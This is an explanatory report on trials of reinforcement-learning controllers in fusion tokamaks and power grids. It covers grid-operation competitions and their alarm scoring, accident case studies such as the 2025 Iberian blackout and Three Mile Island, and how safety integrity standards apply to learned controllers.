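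Simulators also let researchers test a policy's limits without risking a machine. In *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) ran one policy through 1,024 simulated start-ups of EAST, a Chinese tokamak. It held the plasma in the intended configuration to the end in 58% of them, but in only 28% of those with the highest target currents. They believe many of those high-current targets are physically impossible or beyond the equipment. Finding these limits on a real tokamak would have taken hundreds of failed pulses.

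### Why a large tokamak leaves less room for failure

Tokamak engineers want to prevent disruptions more than any other failure. ITER, the international organization building a reactor-scale tokamak in France, describes a disruption as an instability that grows until the plasma rapidly loses its stored heat and magnetic energy. The heat hits the wall, and large electromagnetic forces act on the structure. A disruption can also accelerate electrons to very high energies, and in ITER's tokamak these electrons could melt the inner wall and cause leaks in the water-cooling circuits.

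Small machines survive disruptions because their plasmas hold little energy. In two TCV pulses that disrupted partway through shutdown, the plasma still held about 4 kJ of heat at that moment, roughly enough to warm a liter of water by 1 °C. The energy in a tokamak plasma rises approximately with the fifth power of the machine's size $L$, while the wall area rises only with the square:

$$\frac{\text{energy}}{\text{wall area}} \propto \frac{L^5}{L^2} = L^3$$

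Doubling the size therefore puts about eight times as much energy on each square meter, if the heat spreads evenly. ITER's plasma ring will have about seven times the radius of TCV's, so by this rough rule each square meter would receive about 340 times as much energy.

A few disruptions could irreversibly damage the parts of ITER that face the plasma. Suppose a machine could survive three disruptions and a controller caused one in 5% of its pulses. The controller would cause the third disruption after about 60 pulses on average. Even showing with 95% confidence that a controller's disruption rate is below 5% would take about 60 pulses in a row without a disruption.

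ITER will have a separate protection system that shoots frozen pellets toward the plasma and shatters them on the way in to limit the heat and forces during a disruption. Like an interlock on a chiller, it is meant to protect the machine, not to keep the pulse going.

### Avoiding instabilities, and two runs that failed

*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial on DIII-D of a learned controller meant to prevent tearing instability, a common cause of disruptions. In this instability, the magnetic field lines that confine the plasma break and reconnect. Higher pressure produces more fusion power but often makes the instability more likely. The controller chose the total heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape, and conventional controllers carried out its choices.

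The team trained it in a neural-network model built from past experiments, which predicted the pressure $\beta_N$ and a tearing score $T$ between 0 and 1, 25 milliseconds ahead. The reward was

$$R = \begin{cases}\beta_N & \text{if } T < k\\ k - T & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold $k$ of 0.5 and a pressure of 2.3, the reward drops from 2.3 to about zero as soon as $T$ reaches 0.5. This sudden drop makes it much harder to trade safety for performance than the smooth temperature penalty in the Chinese data centers did. But the protection depends on the accuracy of the predicted score. Errors of 10% in the measured density changed the score by about 20% on average, enough to move a plasma across the threshold.

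Before the learned controller took over, all but one run in the session ended in a disruption, partly because the team had chosen conditions in which tearing is common. Of the four runs under learned control that the paper discusses in detail, two lasted to the planned end and two disrupted.

One of the failures occurred at the most cautious setting, $k = 0.2$. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the controller tried to reduce the heating. But the heating was already at a minimum that the operators had set to keep the plasma in a high-performance state, and the controller had never encountered that minimum in training. The cautious setting made this conflict more likely because the controller repeatedly tried to lower the heating. Conflicting constraints had also left a controller with no legal action at the commercial cooling sites, but there the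 conventional rules could take over.

In the other failed run, a separate fault, which the learned controller could not correct, caused a loss of control over the plasma current. The controller brought the tearing score back down, but the plasma still disrupted because it had too little current.

### Learning between pulses

In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to plan in advance the shutdown at the end of a pulse, when operators reduce the plasma's current and heating. They consider this approach easier to apply to future safety-critical tokamaks than real-time control by a learned policy. Shutdown is risky. In a campaign at JET, a large European tokamak, raising the current by about 15% increased the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to 50%, and most disruptions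 happened during shutdown.

The program learned a model of the plasma from 311 earlier pulses, only five of them in the high-performance range the team wanted to use. It then searched for a shutdown plan that worked in many simulated variations. People entered the plan into TCV's control system, where it stayed fixed during the pulse.

Some of the nine experimental pulses failed. In one, a small error in the plasma's distance from the inner wall made a vertical instability grow about ten times faster, and the plasma disrupted. The team added such errors to the training simulations and retrained the program. A later pulse had similar errors but remained stable. The last five pulses all reached a low current and energy before the plasma ended, including two at a current 20% higher than in the earlier experiments.

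Five successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 45%. Wang and colleagues urge caution about the small sample. They also note that the plans were fairly simple, so a human expert with the same fast simulator might have found similar ones. The simulator may have contributed more than reinforcement learning did.

### Whether the real plants allowed exploration

No team in these trials reported letting a policy try uncertain actions on the real plant to learn from them, as the programs in Google's data center and the commercial buildings did. Several did learn from real operation, but people decided what to change between runs.

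| Trial | Where the policy learned | Exploration by the policy on the plant | What changed between real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | Simulator | None reported | No change reported, even after maintenance |
| Fadhili gas plant | Simulator | None reported | Control expanded in three phases |
| DeepThermal | Records and a learned simulator | None; operators made every change | The design allows retraining every few months |
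| TCV, magnetic control | Simulator | None; randomness removed | Targets and reward, but no training on TCV data |
| DIII-D, instability avoidance | Model learned from past pulses | None reported | The team tried three thresholds |
| TCV, shutdown | Model learned from past pulses | None; plan fixed in advance | Retraining on new pulses, including failures |

When a program learns between runs instead of exploring every few minutes, engineers have time to find out why something failed. But this approach produces much less data and depends on the plant surviving each failure. Wang and colleagues could learn from a disruption because TCV was ready for another pulse afterwards. For ITER, most such lessons would have to come from smaller machines, simulations, or low-power pulses. The backup controller that Hans and colleagues proposed for gas turbines in 2008 would solve this problem only if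 it could also stop an instability that had already begun.

The published trials probably also make learning controllers look more successful than they are. For example, if half of 20 plant trials failed and companies announced nine of the successes but only one of the failures, readers would see a success rate of 90% instead of 50%. All the results from the chemical plant, the gas plant and the power stations come from organizations that built or used the systems, and none of them describes a failed run. The fusion teams also measured their own results, but they published their disruptions and the causes, so other engineers can learn from them.

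## Power grids: evidence mainly from simulation

The fusion teams could stop after a failed pulse and work out what had gone wrong, but a power grid has to supply its customers continuously, and a bad switching decision can black out a region within minutes. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that a program cannot learn by trial and error on the physical network. Researchers have therefore let learning controllers fail many thousands of times on simulated grids.

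### The operator's task and the N-1 rule

*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) lists three main constraints on the operators of a high-voltage transmission grid. They must match generation to demand, keep the voltage within a safe range, and keep every line below its thermal limit. An overloaded line heats up and can sag dangerously close to the ground. Disconnecting it is often better than letting equipment be permanently damaged, but its power then moves to other lines.

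Operators therefore usually follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, together bring 130 MW to a city. Each carries 65 MW, but if one trips, the other must carry all 130 MW, which could start a cascade. To satisfy the rule, the operator can pay a power station near the city to produce 30 MW more and a distant one to produce 30 MW less. Each line then carries 50 MW, half its limit.

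Such changes to generation, known as redispatch, are expensive. Renault (2026), in *Trusted-AI tools to support operators in the Energy Transition*, puts the cost of congestion to German customers at €4.25 billion in 2022. Changing the grid's layout, or topology, costs almost nothing by comparison. Operators can switch a line on or off, or split a substation so that some of its lines no longer connect directly to the others. Physics determines the paths power takes through the grid, so a different layout changes the flow on many lines at once.

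Choosing a substation's layout is difficult because there are so many options. If a substation has two busbars (the conductors that join its equipment), $n$ connected elements can be divided between them in $2^{n-1}$ ways, not counting mirror images. That is 32 for six elements and 32,768 for sixteen, although some of these arrangements are useless. Operators rely heavily on experience to choose among them, and most learning controllers for grids try to do this part of the job.

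### A grid that can black out without harming anyone

RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, launched the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019. Its open-source simulator, Grid2Op, advances in five-minute steps, and a typical test lasts a simulated week, or 2,016 decisions. At each step, the competing program (the agent) receives the complete state of the grid. It can then split or rejoin a substation, switch a line or, in most editions, change generation. Some editions also include batteries.

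Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) set out the main rules of the challenge in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically. After losing a line, the agent must wait some hours before reconnecting it, and it can't keep acting on the same equipment. The test ends in a blackout as soon as any customers lose their supply.

In the 2021 edition, a line could stay overloaded for about 15 minutes before it was disconnected, and an agent had to wait about as long before acting again on the same equipment. Like a chiller's restart timer, this wait can make an otherwise reversible action irreversible. If an agent splits a substation at noon and overloads a line, it cannot rejoin the substation until 12:15, when the line may already be disconnecting. Before then, it can relieve the line only by acting elsewhere, and it has two chances to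 do so, at 12:05 and 12:10.

The simulator handles voltage and the balance between generation and demand, so the agent manages only one of the operator's three main constraints. The basic rules also don't require the grid to survive the loss of an element. To encourage agents to prepare for such losses, the organizers added an "opponent" in 2020, a program that disconnects heavily loaded lines at unpredictable times.

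### How the leading agents chose their actions

More than 300 people took part in the main 2020 competition. An agent scored 0 on a test week if it did no better than an agent that never acted, 80 if it got through the week without a blackout, and up to 100 if it also cut operating costs. Nobody earned any of the last 20 points, so the practical maximum was 80. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 on the track with an opponent and 51.06 on the track with a larger grid and unfamiliar shares of renewable energy. On the track with an opponent, nine of the 24 test weeks went unfinished, almost all in winter, when demand is high.

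For the winning agent, simple expert systems first cut more than 70,000 possible layout changes to 1,000. During a test, a neural network ranked these, and the agent simulated the most promising ones and applied the one that left the lines at the least risk. The leading agents also followed fixed rules. They did nothing while all lines were well below their limits, reconnected lost lines when allowed, and returned the grid to its original layout when it was safe.

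The top ten agents on each track all simulated actions before taking them, but not all used learning. An agent with no learned parts came second on the larger grid with 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu's. It simulated up to 200 well-chosen actions and picked a good one. A team from Huawei measured the contribution of learning more directly. Its hand-built agent scored 40 to 45, a neural network trained to imitate that agent scored 40, and further reinforcement learning raised the score to nearly 50. Van der Sar and colleagues report that the second-placed team in 2022 could not get a learning agent to beat its own brute-force search.

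The simulated check works like a safety filter with an unusually good model, since a simulator also stands in for the real grid. To measure how much agents depended on this, the organizers of a 2023 edition trained them on a simple simulator and tested them on a more realistic one. One agent, described in Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), saw its score fall from 66.24 to 61.74, then recover to 63.29 after some retraining. The loss is fairly small, but both simulators could differ from a real grid in the same ways.

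### Warning the operator in time

Even the best agents blacked out the grid in many of the test weeks. In 2021, the organizers therefore asked agents to warn a human operator when they were about to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, wanted the operator to have about 35 minutes to study the problem, and gave each alarm a score that depended on its timing:

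$$S = 100\left[1-\left(\frac{35-m}{25}\right)^2\right]F, \qquad 10 \le m \le 60$$

Here $m$ is the number of minutes between the alarm and the blackout. $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right area of the grid, out of three, and about 0.67 if it named a wrong one. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but the scores it lists for individual blackouts fit only with the square.) For an alarm 20 minutes before a blackout, the agent earned 64 points if it named the right area and 43 if it named a wrong one. It lost 200 points for a blackout with no timely alarm and earned 100 for a week without a blackout. The alarm score made up 30% of the total and the operating score 70%.

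An agent could have met these conditions by raising alarms constantly, so the organizers also modeled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three. An agent that had used up its budget could raise only one alarm every 16 hours.

The winner scored 57.45 overall. The winner and the runner-up each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner gave a timely warning of five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up did so for four of its eight. Judging by the individual scores, the agents named the right area in only one of these nine warnings. Random guessing among three areas would get three right on average.

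The winning agent sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or around 80 over the roughly 130 simulated days it kept the grid running. The alarms gave useful warning of five blackouts. Some of the others may have been about real problems that the agent then resolved by itself. But an operator who prepared to take over 80 times and was needed only about five times would probably start paying less attention.

Alarms were sometimes well timed by luck. In two of the weeks, both agents' last alarms came at about the right time only because the agents had no budget left to send another. In a different week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, which was too early to count. It then made a long series of changes that moved the grid far from its original layout without solving the problem. An operator taking over at that point would have to deal with the emergency on an unfamiliar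 grid.

The winner's other three alarms came only ten minutes before the blackout. Most such late alarms followed the sudden loss of a high-voltage line. Under the N-1 rule, the grid was already insecure before the line was lost, so the alarm should have come then.

Marot and colleagues tested this idea with simple alarm rules on 24 month-long scenarios that all ended in a blackout. The first rule sent an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. The second also simulated the loss of each line the opponent could attack.

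| Agent that runs the grid | Timely alarms, first rule | Timely alarms, second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Searches for the best action by simulation | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

Looking ahead helped both agents, but the more capable one remained much harder to predict. If an agent never acts, an overload with a line out almost always ends in a blackout. An agent that solves the easy problems fails only in complicated situations that a simple rule doesn't detect. As agents improve, warnings will probably have to come from a system that accounts for which problems the agent can solve.

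The competition measured only the first part of a handover, the warning. No human operator took part, and each test ended with the blackout, whether or not there had been a warning. Tests with real operators would be needed to show whether 35 minutes is long enough for a person to understand the grid's condition, choose a remedy and carry it out.

### Alerts about particular lines

The 2023 edition brought the warnings closer to the N-1 rule. Agents had to send an alert when they expected to be unable to cope with the loss of a particular line within the next hour. The default reward in RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* depends on what happens in the 12 steps after an attack on the line:

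| Outcome after the attack | Alert sent beforehand | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Grid survives | −1 | +1 |
| Blackout | +2 | −10 |

If $p$ is the probability that the attack will cause a blackout, an agent trained on this reward should send an alert when

$$2p-(1-p) > -10p+(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{7}$$

The reward therefore favors an alert once the risk reaches about 14%. Most alerts near that threshold would prove unnecessary, which is reasonable when a missed blackout is so much worse than a false alarm. RTE could make agents more cautious by increasing the penalty for an unannounced blackout. But an alert affects the reward only if the opponent attacks the line, so an operator might see many more false alarms than the agent is penalized for.

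Artelys, a French optimization company, reported that its agent came first with an overall score of 64.96. The agent's assistant score, which covers alerts, was 61.13, compared with 48.97 and 46.55 for its closest rivals. One of those rivals ran the grid slightly better, so the Artelys agent's higher alert score put it first. Van der Sar and colleagues, however, name another team as the winner and put Artelys second. At a separate 2023 event, the winning team scored 58.98, according to TU Delft's *PowerWeb L2RPN Session*.

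These scores make it hard to judge how reliable the agents were. *Multi-Agent System Improved from L2RPN2023 Challenge Victory*, by danglive, reports clearer results for a later version of a competition entry. The system completed 150 of 208 test weeks. Including the parts of weeks before it failed, it ran the grid for about 174 weeks and blacked it out 58 times, or once every three weeks. The opponent makes the simulated grid much harsher than a real one, so the real rate would be lower, but no transmission company could accept a rate close to this.

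### Advice or control in real control rooms

RTE's own researchers do not expect such agents to run a grid alone. In *AI assistant congestion management*, Marot (2022) writes that the agents are still far from nearly perfect, will not be deployed autonomously and would not have operators' trust. The researchers aim to build an assistant that communicates with operators and leaves them in control. Artelys is working with TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, on a tool that suggests grid layouts for the next day. Operators have hours rather than minutes to check its suggestions, and can reject them without harm.

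The best-known installation, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, controls voltage rather than the grid's layout. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2020) report in *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* that they deployed a software prototype in the control center of the provincial power company. They trained its agents in advance, and retrained them periodically during use, to regulate voltages and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines.

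Software was deployed in a control center in Jiangsu, but that doesn't show that it sends commands to equipment, so this evidence is not enough to count Jiangsu as an example of autonomous control. Duan's *Grid Mind* describes a voltage-control project in terms that could mean either autonomous control or advice to operators. It calls the agent "closed-loop" and says it can form autonomous strategies, but it also says these strategies are meant to support operators in taking action.

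An early GridMind experiment also shows why a perfect score in simulation can mean little. The agent corrected every voltage problem in tests on a 14-bus grid (a bus is a connection point) when no lines were out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the agent had learned just two sets of generator setpoints, which worked in every scenario. An engineer could have programmed those two sets directly.

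Some systems act on their own. One Chinese grid company is piloting a reinforcement-learning agent for dispatch, the minute-by-minute direction of power stations and lines. When solar output surged on a hot June day, the agent ordered hydropower units to stop and changed how five lines at 10 and 35 kV were operating, which ended a reverse flow of power. These are local lines with much lower voltages than a transmission grid, so a mistake there would affect fewer customers, and the larger grid could usually help restore their supply.

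ISO New England, which operates the grid in six US states, has studied learned voltage control more thoroughly, but only in simulation. In *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on two smaller model grids with errors of up to 20% in the lines' electrical properties, then tested them on accurate models. The agents still kept voltages within limits but were worse at reducing losses. On a detailed model of New England's own grid, an agent corrected the voltage in a single step in all 5,000 tests, which covered ten outages that were not in its training data.

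These results are encouraging for two problems that operators worry about, a wrong model and an unfamiliar outage. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for correct voltages moved all 17 of a grid's adjustable transformers in 2,605 of 10,000 tests. Unnecessary adjustments wear out equipment, as frequent starts wear out a chiller. The agent made fewer unnecessary adjustments when it was rewarded for each transformer it left alone.

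### Safer agents in recent work

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 tries to build operators' requirements into the agents. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark by researchers at MIT, RTE, National Grid ESO and other institutions, adds safety constraints and operators' rules of thumb. *RL2Grid* concludes that standard reinforcement-learning methods struggle with these tasks and that grids will need new methods.

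In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), a learned policy proposes a change to the grid, and a separate, fixed program simulates the result one step ahead. If any line would exceed 98% of its limit, the program rejects the change and does nothing instead. The researchers trained the policy only on a small 14-bus grid, then tested it on larger ones.

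But doing nothing is a poor fallback when the grid is already overloaded. Suppose a line is at 115% of its limit and the policy finds a change that would bring it to 102%. Applied strictly, the rule rejects the change because 102% is above the 98% threshold, and the line stays at 115% until it disconnects. A better rule would compare acting with doing nothing, as the competition agents did when they chose the action that left the lines least loaded. Simulating one step also does not show that the grid would survive the loss of another line.

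Simulating every action for every possible failure takes a lot of computing. For the combined European grid model, Renault describes a requirement to check 10,000 possible failures at each of 24 points in time within five minutes, or 800 a second. That covers only one planned layout at each time, without any alternatives. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) reduces the work by training a neural network to predict which actions are likely to cause overloads, so that the agent considers only a few. The method balances speed and performance well on three simulated grids, but more specialized methods still do better on the 118-bus grid, where the predictions need to improve. A prediction error could also make the agent discard, without simulating it, the only action that would have saved the grid.

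### What simulation can test, and what it leaves out

A simulator can reveal failures that are too rare to appear in a short live trial. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach*, Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans (2020) trained an agent on a single scenario and tested it on 1,000 simulated weeks, or about 19 years. The agent completed 965 of them. At that failure rate, a week-long trial on a real grid would have had a 96.5% chance of ending without a failure.

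An agent would have to run for 30 years without a blackout before we could be 95% confident that it causes less than one a decade (by the rule of three). At the speed danglive reports, a simulator could run those 30 years in about two days. Researchers can also look for weaknesses deliberately. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trains a program to attack the grid, then uses the attacks to train a more robust agent, because learning agents struggle to adapt when lines are disconnected.

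These tests cover only the failures that someone has included in the simulator. Grid2Op gives its agents complete and correct readings. On a real grid, a faulty sensor could show a line at 90% of its limit when it is actually at 105%. An agent that acts only at higher loads would do nothing, and a simulated check would start from the same wrong reading and find no problem. The line could then disconnect without warning.

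Protection equipment can also operate incorrectly, for example by tripping a healthy line. The competitions cover this in part, because an opponent's attack looks much the same to the agent as a mistaken trip. But in the 2020 and 2021 editions, the opponent could attack only ten lines, and only one at a time. A wrong setting repeated in several protection devices might disconnect several lines at once, and an agent could do very well in the competition without ever encountering that.

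Grid2Op's five-minute steps leave out fast events. It calculates power flows once the grid has settled after each change, but on a real grid, voltage and frequency can swing within seconds and disconnect power stations before the grid settles. Grid2Op also manages voltage for the agent, so it cannot test how an agent would handle rising voltages like those behind the 2025 Iberian blackout. More detailed simulators can model such events, but they take longer to run and require engineers to know how each power station's controls and protection will respond.

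Running an agent in shadow mode in a control room, as danglive proposes for a first stage, would expose it to real measurements, including their gaps and errors. Making those measurements usable is a large task. Renault identifies building datasets to train and validate the models, and supplying the models with data during operation, as main obstacles to moving from a competition to the control room. Even years in shadow mode would expose the agent to few severe disturbances.

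## Accident reports and safety standards

Severe disturbances are rare, so much of what engineers know about them comes from investigations of past accidents. Conventional equipment and human error, not learning controllers, caused the four accidents described below. They show how quickly a plant can become impossible to save, and what people did in the time they had.

The documented failures of learning controllers on real equipment are smaller. Two plasmas disrupted under learned control on the DIII-D tokamak, two offline methods overheated a small server room at Tsinghua University, and a house in Indiana got uncomfortably cold. This short list is weak evidence of safety, because few plants use learning controllers and companies have little reason to publish their failures.

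### Spain and Portugal: 24 seconds

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power completely. It was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first in which rising voltage caused the collapse. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, presents the findings of the 49-expert panel that investigated.

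Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage. To hold it down, operators rely on generators to absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. They can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

The voltage began to vary noticeably at 10:30 that morning. At 12:03, according to Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*, an unusual oscillation began and lasted more than four minutes. The Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations with measures they had agreed on in advance. These measures also raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. Operators had disconnected some reactors while the oscillations were pulling the voltage down, and by 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

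| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

As each group of generators disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The operators had to connect reactors by hand, and Power Magazine reports that they had no time to decide and act. According to pv magazine, they also could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short of the reactive power the grid needed. A supervisory program that decides every five minutes would have had an 8% chance of making a decision during those 24 seconds.

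Automatic protection also failed to stop the collapse. Both countries' defense plans disconnected customers, the standard remedy when generation is too low. But disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

The last good chance to prevent the blackout therefore probably came before the first generator disconnected, when the voltage was still within its limits. Spain let its 400 kV grid run at up to 435 kV, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Meyer-Tien explains in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. A learning controller whose only voltage constraint was 435 kV could have obeyed it and still let the voltage reach a level at which generators could disconnect. Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain.

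### Two data centers that lost their cooling

On 14 October 2023, the cooling failed at a Singapore data center that hosted computers for two banks, DBS and Citibank. *Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, from Nanyang Technological University, reports the explanation given by Equinix, which managed the site. Equinix said a contractor's mistake produced an incorrect signal that closed the valves on the chilled-water buffer tanks. These tanks store cold water that can give operators time to recover from a cooling failure, but the closed valves cut off that supply. Equinix also uses a learning program to adjust cooling, but it attributed this failure to the contractor.

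Mondo Visione's *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023) reproduces the government's account of what followed when a room grew too warm and banks' systems shut down.

| Time | Event | Time since first failed access |
|---|---|---|
| 2:54 pm | Customers' attempts to use the banks' services begin to fail | – |
| 7:05 pm | Citibank's services start to return | 4 h 11 min |
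| 8:21 pm | DBS's services start to return | 5 h 27 min |
| 4:47 am | The last failed attempts | 13 h 53 min |

Both banks immediately tried to move to their backup data centers. A network misconfiguration delayed DBS, and connectivity problems delayed Citibank. About 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions failed. Singapore's financial regulator requires banks to be able to restore critical systems within four hours. Both banks had tested their backup sites every year without discovering these faults. The planned handovers at the two commercial cooling sites were far more frequent, but they too took place under ordinary conditions.

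In November 2025, a cooling failure at a data center in Aurora, Illinois, stopped trading for more than ten hours on the markets of CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest derivatives exchanges. CyrusOne, the data center's owner, said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). The cooling system overloaded, and the temperature rose.

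CME had a backup site near New York but decided against using it. According to a person familiar with the decision, CME's information had suggested a short outage (Insurance Journal, 2025). The problem was a wrong forecast rather than slow reactions. If moving to a backup takes two hours and the repair crew always expects to finish within one, waiting will always look better, even in the tenth hour of an outage. Operators can avoid this by setting a deadline in advance and moving when it passes, whatever the latest estimate.

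### Three Mile Island: two hours and the wrong diagnosis

Just after 4:00 am on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The plant's automatic systems responded correctly at first.

| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay still produces about 6% as much heat as before |
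| 13 seconds | A relief valve that should close stays open, and cooling water escapes through it |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | Operators stop one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute |
| 5½ minutes | Water in the reactor begins to turn to steam |
| About 2¼ hours | The water level is below the top of the reactor core |
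| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a second valve and stop the leak |

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not reduced the flow from the emergency pumps. About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The pumps automatically supplied about three times that rate, which was more than enough to replace the lost water. After the operators intervened, the pumps supplied less than a third of the rate of the leak.

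The operators acted as they did because they judged the amount of water in the system by the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor, and they had been trained not to let that tank fill completely. Normally a high level meant plenty of water in the system. This time, steam in the reactor was pushing water into the tank, so the level rose while the core was losing its cooling.

The control panel also misled them. A light went out when the valve lost the electric power that held it open, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. As with the lost thermostat commands in the Indiana house, the remedy is to measure what the equipment actually did. More than 100 alarms also went off within minutes, and one operator later recalled wanting to throw the alarm panel away.

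Two hours was not enough for people who had misunderstood the problem, although it exceeds almost any estimate of the time needed to detect a problem, decide and hand over control. They made the accident worse by overriding the safety system. Engineers adding a learning controller therefore need to decide who can override the interlocks, and on what evidence, as well as who can override the controller.

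### Independent layers of protection

Safety engineers assume that any safeguard will sometimes fail, so they use several. In a chemical plant, the ordinary control system keeps the process within its normal range. If it fails, an alarm alerts an operator. If the operator doesn't respond in time, an interlock stops the equipment. If the interlock fails too, a relief valve or containment wall may limit the damage. Each layer should be able to prevent or limit the accident by itself and should share as few parts as possible with the others.

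Two international standards govern the interlocks. IEC 61508 covers electrical and programmable safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants such as refineries. They grade each safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, the grade depends on how often it fails when needed. A simple interlock with no backup, whose hidden faults arise at a rate $\lambda$ and which technicians test at intervals of $T$, has an average chance of failure of about

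$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

because a fault remains undiscovered for half the test interval on average. A temperature switch with two hidden faults per million hours and a test every year has a failure chance of about 0.9%, which falls in SIL 2. If the owner tests it only every five years, the chance rises to 4.4%, and it drops to SIL 1.

Suppose that a controller would overheat a machine once a year without protection, that operators catch nine cases out of ten, and that this switch is left to handle the rest. The machine will overheat about once in 1,140 years. If an optimizer then runs the plant closer to its limits, so that the machine would overheat once a month without protection, the interval falls to about 95 years, even though the switch is unchanged. The switch now has to act 1.2 times a year on average, and the standards use different bands for functions that have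 to act more than once a year, so the original assessment no longer applies. Engineers should therefore estimate how often a learning controller will trigger the interlocks before they rely on the interlocks' ratings.

The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If the operators and the switch rely on the same sensor, and that sensor is stuck at a harmless-looking value 1% of the time, the original 1,140 years falls to about 90. The faulty sensors at the commercial cooling sites make this a realistic concern.

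### Safety integrity levels and the length of trials

For functions that act often or continuously, the standards limit the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each band.

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 34 years |
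| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 34,000 years |

Even the lowest level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and showing this through operation alone takes about 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The trials in the Chinese data center ran for a little over 2,000 hours, so they would have had to run almost 150 times as long. The distillation column in Japan would have to repeat its first year more than 30 times.

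A fleet of a hundred identical plants could accumulate 300,000 hours in only 125 days, but the result would hold only if they all ran the same controller and failed independently. The program at the commercial cooling sites retrained its controller every day, so strictly speaking its record covered about 45 slightly different controllers at each site.

Manufacturers of safety systems calculate the hardware's failure rate from its components and develop the software through a strict process of specification, review and testing, rather than relying on operating hours alone. The software process works for a few lines of logic that stop a chiller at a certain pressure because an engineer can trace every line to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a neural network.

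IEC 61511 demands little of the ordinary control system. Unless engineers develop that system to the safety standard, they may not assume that it fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years). If they count it as a layer of protection, they may assume it reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. A learning controller can therefore serve as the ordinary control system without proof that its decisions are safe, provided the other layers can handle its failures.

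### What standards bodies and security agencies advise

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 barely mentions AI, except to recommend against using it to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in 2024, covers AI more fully. It separates AI that performs a safety function from AI that controls equipment while conventional safety functions protect it. Most learning controllers in data centers and buildings belong to the second group. The report also covers AI used to design safety functions.

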